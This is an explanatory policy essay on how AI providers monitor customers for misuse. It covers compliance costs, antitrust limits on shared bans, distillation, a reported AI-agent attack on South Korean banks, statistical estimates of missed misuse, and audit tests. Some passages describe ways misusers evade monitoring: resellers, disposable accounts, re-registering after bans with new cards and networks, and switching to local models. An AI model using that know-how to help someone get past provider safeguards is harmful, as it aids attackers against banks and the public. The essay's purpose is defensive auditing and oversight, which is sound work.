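Every provider pays about the same for some parts of monitoring, such as writing procedures, buying software and having someone on call at night. Suppose these cost $3 million a year in total, each customer pays $240 a year, and each identity check costs $2. The last column shows a small provider that buys most of these parts from a service it shares with other providers.

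| | Large provider | Small provider | Small provider using a shared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 10 million | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Annual revenue | $2.4 billion | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Fixed compliance cost | $3 million | $3 million | $300,000 |
| Fixed cost per customer | $0.30 | $150 | $15 |
| Fixed cost and identity checks, as a share of revenue | About 1% | About 63% | About 7% |

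Real banks show the same pattern, but the gap between small and large banks is much smaller than in the invented example, partly because a bank's compliance costs rise with the number and riskiness of its customers. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office examined what 11 banks spent complying with anti-money-laundering rules, which include customer checks. The cost was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. The study could not include any banks that compliance costs had kept from opening.

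Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects that large AI companies want such costs. In September 2026 he said that companies lobbying for regulation were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, and he was talking about companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. A rule can benefit established companies and still be worth having. A small host running a powerful open-weight model can do as much harm as a large host, and if the law exempts small hosts entirely, misusers will move to them.

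Foreign competitors have a similar worry about customer checks at cloud companies. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, report that French AI experts warned President Macron that the proposed US scheme could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing other countries' development. The experts also feared it would expose trade secrets, because American cloud companies would have to report details of foreign customers' training runs. Allison and Triolo note that the French developer Mistral, which had an obvious interest, may have influenced this view. They suggest instead that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information, while cloud companies only confirm that a report exists. This would keep the details away from a cloud company that sells competing models, though it depends on governments trusting one another's checks.

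### When companies exclude a customer together

A provider has much more legal freedom to turn away a customer on its own than to agree with other providers to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on such agreements, forbids agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains the two tests that courts apply. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A group boycott, which is an agreement not to deal with someone, can fall under either test, depending partly on the companies' market power.

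Suppose one provider warns another that an account using a certain payment card asked for help growing a dangerous virus. The second provider checks its own records and closes a matching account. This is probably lawful, because the second provider made its own decision. If the five largest providers instead agreed that a ban by one meant a ban by all, a banned customer could call the agreement a boycott. That claim would be stronger if the customer were a startup competing with the providers.

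Sharing information can harm competition even if nobody agrees to exclude anyone. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the US government accused Agri Stats of helping meat producers raise prices and cut output by collecting data and circulating it among them. A warning about a misuser should therefore leave out the customer's prices, sales and product plans, which another provider doesn't need in order to find the account.

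Companies have little official guidance on what cooperation antitrust law allows. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. ICLE (2026), a research centre that favours light regulation, wants the agencies to restore a safe harbour for companies whose combined market share is no more than 20%. That could help small providers but probably not OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, which would need separate guidance on security warnings.

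Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reported in August that the antitrust agencies had issued nothing on AI security. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made its members wary of even discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed how to stop it at all. The companies may also hold back because few want to help a competitor. The forum has no startup members, so small providers can miss warnings that larger rivals receive.

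The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information about listed AI security risks, including biological weapons and distillation by Chinese-controlled companies that threatens national security. They could also agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI if they first notified the Justice Department. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it, and a company that claimed the exemption would have to prove that it qualified.

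The bill's information-sharing exemption explicitly excludes boycotts and exchanges of prices and costs. The bill has no such exclusion for agreements to limit release or use, so companies might argue that they could jointly refuse particular customers. The government would have to keep the companies' notice secret, so those customers might never learn why they were refused. Congress should extend the ban on boycotts to these agreements, or require the companies to notify any customer they exclude and let an independent body hear the customer's objection.

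Much of the opposition to exemptions concerns a larger request, to let competitors slow AI development together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for this permission in September. Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both this and new regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for joint slowdowns, though several wanted official guidance. One warned that industries had long used safety to justify anti-competitive standards.

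These objections are much weaker against a warning about one dangerous account, because such a warning leaves every company free to sell what it likes. Agency guidance would help companies share these warnings, but as Just Security notes, it wouldn't stop private lawsuits or state-law claims. A narrow exemption for sharing warnings is therefore reasonable even if Congress rejects an exemption for agreements to slow development.

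### Distillation as a test case

Preventing distillation serves a provider's commercial interests and, if the provider is right about the danger, public security. According to Just Security, the companies argue that a copied model doesn't reliably inherit the original's safeguards, and that if its developer releases it with open weights, users can cheaply remove any it has. Meserole testified that distillation had helped narrow the American lead from 12 to 18 months to four to six months. A shorter lead also gives American companies less time to sell a model before a cheaper rival arrives.

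Critics put more weight on the sales. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) summarises a Scientific American article in which Peter Hall observed that the companies' most obvious interest was in protecting their lead. Lichtenberg noted that American companies demanded action against foreign copying while defending their own data collection as fair use. These points are a reason for independent checks, but they don't show who opened the accounts.

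A company's motive matters more when it proposes a remedy. Closing accounts opened with stolen cards doesn't hurt honest businesses, but restricting an accused lab's access to chips would also stop its legitimate research. A company or government proposing that restriction should therefore show how much danger it would prevent, in addition to proving that the lab copied a model.

The Senate bill handles mixed motives badly. It protects cooperation only if its "exclusive purpose" is security and no more than an insubstantial part of it serves anything else. Preventing distillation also protects revenue, so a strict court could deny the exemption in one of the cases the bill was written for, while a lenient one could let companies use security as a pretext. A better test would be whether the cooperation was necessary to reduce the danger and whether something less restrictive would have worked.

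### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with all four problems, and several create new ones.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier between safety and product staff | Copying of customers' products | Staff can change jobs or pass on what they know |
| Size thresholds | Compliance costs | Misusers can move to exempt providers |
| Shared verification service | Compliance costs | One breach or mistake affects customers of many providers |
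| Published criteria | Favouring some customers over others | Detailed rules help people evade them |
| Appeals | Wrongful or selective refusals | A small business may fail before it gets an answer |
| Independent review | Refusals to rivals and disputed accusations | The reviewer needs access to confidential records |

With a barrier, safety investigators can open a customer's requests, but product staff see only totals for large groups of customers. Even a large group can reveal one customer's business if that customer accounts for most of the use, as Amazon's car-boot organiser shows, so the provider should withhold those totals too. An auditor can check who opened which records. Investigators who move to a product team could have to wait before working on anything that competes with a customer they investigated.

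Size thresholds work best for exempting small providers from paperwork. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small provider could be excused from annual reports but still have to check who wants help with dangerous biology. A shared verification service would make those checks affordable. It would need to return only the result of each check and let each provider decide whom to serve, because otherwise it would become a joint ban list, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

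Published criteria and appeals matter most when a provider refuses a competitor, or when the government helps choose the customers. The provider should have to say whether it is refusing because of misuse, ownership or a shortage of chips, because a customer would need different evidence to contest each reason. An independent reviewer could then check whether the provider treated similar customers the same way. Existing customers should keep their access during the review unless there is evidence of serious misuse. The two and a half months' notice that Cursor got would be a reasonable minimum, whereas Windsurf's five days left almost no time to appeal or find another supplier.

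## Estimating what monitoring misses

A monitoring regime can treat customers fairly and still miss most of the misuse it is meant to find. Providers can't tell from their own records how much misuse they miss, so the amount has to be estimated from other evidence.

### Open-weight models on private machines

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines what outsiders can still learn about open-weight models that run where no provider can monitor them. It focuses on models that people use to make child sexual abuse images or non-consensual sexual images of adults.

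Hosting sites record how often people download a model. For a modified model, they also show any example images its maker uploads and, if the maker names it, the model it is based on. One study cited by Mai and colleagues found 35,000 small add-on files on public sites that could make an image model produce non-consensual images of particular people. Anyone with a few pictures and a home computer can train such a file.

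These records are better evidence of which models are available than of what people do with them. One download may go to a curious student or to a gang that copies the file to fifty machines. Makers can lie about a model's origins, and the records stop once people share it in private forums. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which gives investigators a list of names but doesn't restrict what those people do with the model.

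A model's outputs may also contain a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the model. Developers can use watermarks to track images that people share, but they can't investigate images that never leave the machine they were made on. A watermarked image on a seized device may help police show that the suspect made the image rather than downloaded it. Studies conflict on whether users can remove a watermark by training the model further.

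Investigators of cyberattacks have similar difficulties. The South Korean security firm Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used or experimented with language models on its own machines. These signs suggest that state hackers are interested in local models, but they don't show how much the hackers rely on them.

### How much an excluded user loses

Someone banned by a provider can use an open-weight model instead, so the effect of a ban depends partly on how good those models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

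The gap appears to be wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on tests of hacking skills. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) expresses a similar gap in terms of task length. Using data from the evaluator METR, it estimated in September that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, and that closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If a closed model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, an open-weight model could complete half of those that take about seven. A user with a three-hour task would lose little by switching to the open-weight model.

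An honest user who is turned away loses this whole difference. A misuser may lose less, because the closed model would have refused some of their requests anyway. A hacker may even prefer a weaker model that answers everything.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In October 2026, investigators learned a great deal about one attacker's use of AI without relying on a provider's logs. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the attacks came to light on 30 September. Two weeks later, South Korea's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

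On 7 October, the US security firm CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which describes servers and other infrastructure behind the campaign. The attacker mainly used ARTEX, a free tool that automates penetration testing. ARTEX has no model of its own and has to connect to outside ones, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

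*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes how CrowdStrike linked the attacks to one network address, where it found ARTEX and a folder that anyone on the internet could open. A document in the folder contained instructions in Chinese for a model on how to carry out penetration tests, along with the address of a server in Hong Kong. That server had more open folders, which contained ARTEX settings and Claude Code session histories.

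In one session, the user asked for a CV as a security researcher and gave an age of 26, a university and a town in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, but they don't prove who it was. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the attacker also gave a 2007 birth date, which doesn't fit that age. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

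Several companies may each have had part of the evidence. ARTEX mostly used a DeepSeek model, which the attacker probably reached through a reseller, so DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account. The attacker also ran some Claude Code sessions on other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, so the requests in those sessions may not have reached Anthropic. CrowdStrike says the attacker asked Claude where to sell the stolen data, but Bot Mutiny points out that it is unclear which model ran the remaining sessions.

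None of these accounts reports that a provider detected the campaign, banned the attacker or warned the banks. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. A provider may have noticed something without disclosing it, but CrowdStrike found its suspect through records on the attacker's server. If the attacker had closed those folders, investigators might have had little more than the 33 network addresses the authorities had found by early October.

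Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the attacker wasn't hiding. That is a fair point about finding this suspect, but it is little evidence about more careful attackers. Identity checks are also meant to keep people out, but stricter checks at Anthropic or xAI would still have left this attacker with the DeepSeek model used for most of the work.

Better security at the banks would have helped no matter which model the attacker used. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do, and he replied, "All of it." But Meyers also blamed the poor security of the systems the attacker broke into. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October.

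ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its code after the attacks, but modified copies in English and Korean remain available. Goemans and colleagues had warned in June that once people know how to build such a system around a model, the method spreads freely.

### Estimating the cases nobody found

An auditor can estimate the total number of malicious operations from the overlap between two lists of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

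Suppose a provider finds 400 operations that misused its model in a year. Outside investigators, working from victims' computers and public posts, find 100 operations that used the same model, and 40 of them are also on the provider's list. If those 100 are typical, the provider finds 40% of all operations, so the total is 400 × 100 / 40 = 1,000. The two lists contain 460 different operations, so neither source found the other 540.

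Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could easily be anywhere between about 770 and 1,200 because of chance. The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the two sources are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless operators are easier for everyone to catch. The table shows how the same two lists could come from 1,500 operations.

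| | Careless operations | Careful operations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Found by the provider | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Found by outside investigators | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| On both lists | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Missed by both | 176 | 864 | 1,040 |

An auditor who saw only the last column would still estimate 1,000 operations and conclude that 540 had escaped both sources. The true number is 1,040, most of them careful operations. The auditor could correct this by estimating each group separately, which gives 300 × 60 / 36 = 500 careless operations and 100 × 40 / 4 = 1,000 careful ones. But the second estimate depends on only four matches, and a fifth would lower it to 800.

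Tips cause a similar error. If the provider learned of ten of the 40 shared cases from the investigators, it found only 390 operations by itself, 30 of which the investigators also found, and the estimate rises to 1,300. The auditor therefore needs to know who found each case first.

Other problems make the estimate too high. A provider may mostly catch people who write malware, while investigators mostly catch those who use it, so the lists overlap less than they would by chance. The auditor may also miss that two cases with different names are the same operation.

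The method can't count operations that one source had no chance of finding. A group that uses only a local model will never be on a provider's list, so including such groups among the investigators' 100 would make the provider's monitoring look worse than it is. The South Korean case would be hard to classify in an estimate of what Anthropic's monitoring misses, because it is unclear which sessions used its models.

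### Testing the regime directly

In a planted test, people hired by an auditor stage misuse on a live service without telling the staff who look for it. The auditor knows which operations were staged, so it can count how many the provider misses. If the testers stage 50 operations and the provider finds 30, the provider's detection rate for operations like these is about 60%, plus or minus roughly 13 percentage points. The test should include some operations spread over several accounts or weeks, which are harder to catch.

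| Test | What to record | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy applicants | How many unsuitable applicants get vetted access, and how many suitable ones don't | The decoys may be less convincing than real front companies |
| Planted misuse | The share of staged operations the provider finds | Real misusers may use methods the testers didn't think of |
| Time from first misuse to ban | The typical delay, and how much the user did with the model before the ban | Operations nobody found have no recorded delay |
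| Return of banned users | How many get back in, and how soon | The provider counts only those it recognises |
| Refusals of legitimate users | The share refused, by profession | A low average can hide many refusals in a small field |
| Independent access to records | Whether an auditor's counts match the company's | The company may choose which records to provide |

A provider's average delay before a ban goes up if it gets better at finding operations that have been running for months, so a longer delay doesn't necessarily mean worse monitoring. When misuse is planted, the auditor knows when it began and can also count the cases the provider missed. The provider should compare the delay with how fast attackers work. The South Korean campaign ran from late September to early October, so a provider that usually took three weeks to ban such a user would probably have acted too late.

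An auditor who tests a provider's screening with decoy applicants should include both honest and dishonest ones. These could be a real security firm with little paperwork and a well-documented company that hides its owner. A provider that rejects everyone would stop the company but wrongly turn away the security firm. The auditor should agree on rules with the provider's leadership beforehand, because forging identity documents is a crime even when it is done for a test.

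Auditors can also use staged accounts to test how well a provider keeps banned users out. After a ban, the tester tries to sign up again with a new email address, then with a new card and a different network. The results would show which changes are enough to get back in. OpenAI failed to recognise the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, which is a reason to run this test regularly.

The law limits some planted tests. Mai and colleagues note that the United States has no legal exemption for testing whether an AI system can produce child abuse images. England and Wales created one in 2026 for organisations the government approves, but it was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues wrote. Until such exemptions are in operation, auditors will know least about how well monitoring detects this kind of misuse, which is one of the worst.

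All these tests work better if someone outside the provider chooses the sample and can see the original records. Otherwise the provider could warn its reviewers or leave out embarrassing cases.

### Why a count of bans is not enough

A provider's detection rate can change greatly even if it bans 400 malicious operations in each of two years. If the total number of malicious operations rose from 1,000 to 4,000, the rate fell from 40% to 10%. If the total fell from 1,000 to 500, perhaps because the checks discouraged people, the rate doubled to 80%.

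The number of banned accounts is even less informative. One reseller may open 5,000 accounts, and banning each as it appears adds 5,000 to the total while the reseller keeps using the model. A provider can also raise its count by banning more innocent people. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in early 2026 could therefore reflect more misuse, better detection, more disposable accounts, stricter rules or some mixture of these. Only estimates and tests like those above can distinguish between these explanations.

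### Whether strict checks drive people to unmonitored models

Critics of strict checks warn that they push users towards models nobody monitors. Some misusers have moved, including the operator of the biology platform behind the chikungunya application, who did so after Anthropic's bans. Goemans and colleagues expect malicious users to turn to open-weight models as those improve, because they won't need to defeat a closed model's safeguards. That is a prediction, though, and while Kimsuky has experimented with local models, this doesn't show that it did so because of a provider's checks.

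Open-weight models have become popular. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Fireworks, which hosts such models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. Price is a simpler explanation for this than a desire to avoid identity checks. In Mozilla's comparison, an open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Fireworks can also monitor its customers, so much of this traffic can still be monitored.

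A better test would compare usage before and after a provider introduces a check. If the check drives people away, security work on open-weight models should rise soon afterwards, and by more than other programming work, which the check doesn't affect. Routing services have the data to make this comparison for hosted models. The data would miss people who switch to running models on their own machines, so researchers would also need to ask rejected applicants what they did next.

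Until someone does this, nobody can say how many people strict checks drive away, but the checks can be worthwhile even if some people leave. Suppose a check turns away 100 misusers, of whom 30 give up, 20 return under false names and 50 switch to open-weight models. The provider loses sight of those 50, but they now have weaker tools. If an open-weight model can already do what those users want to do, the provider has lost sight of them and gained little. If it can't, the check may give defenders several months to prepare. Providers should therefore reserve the strictest checks for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, and review those checks each time a better open-weight model comes out.
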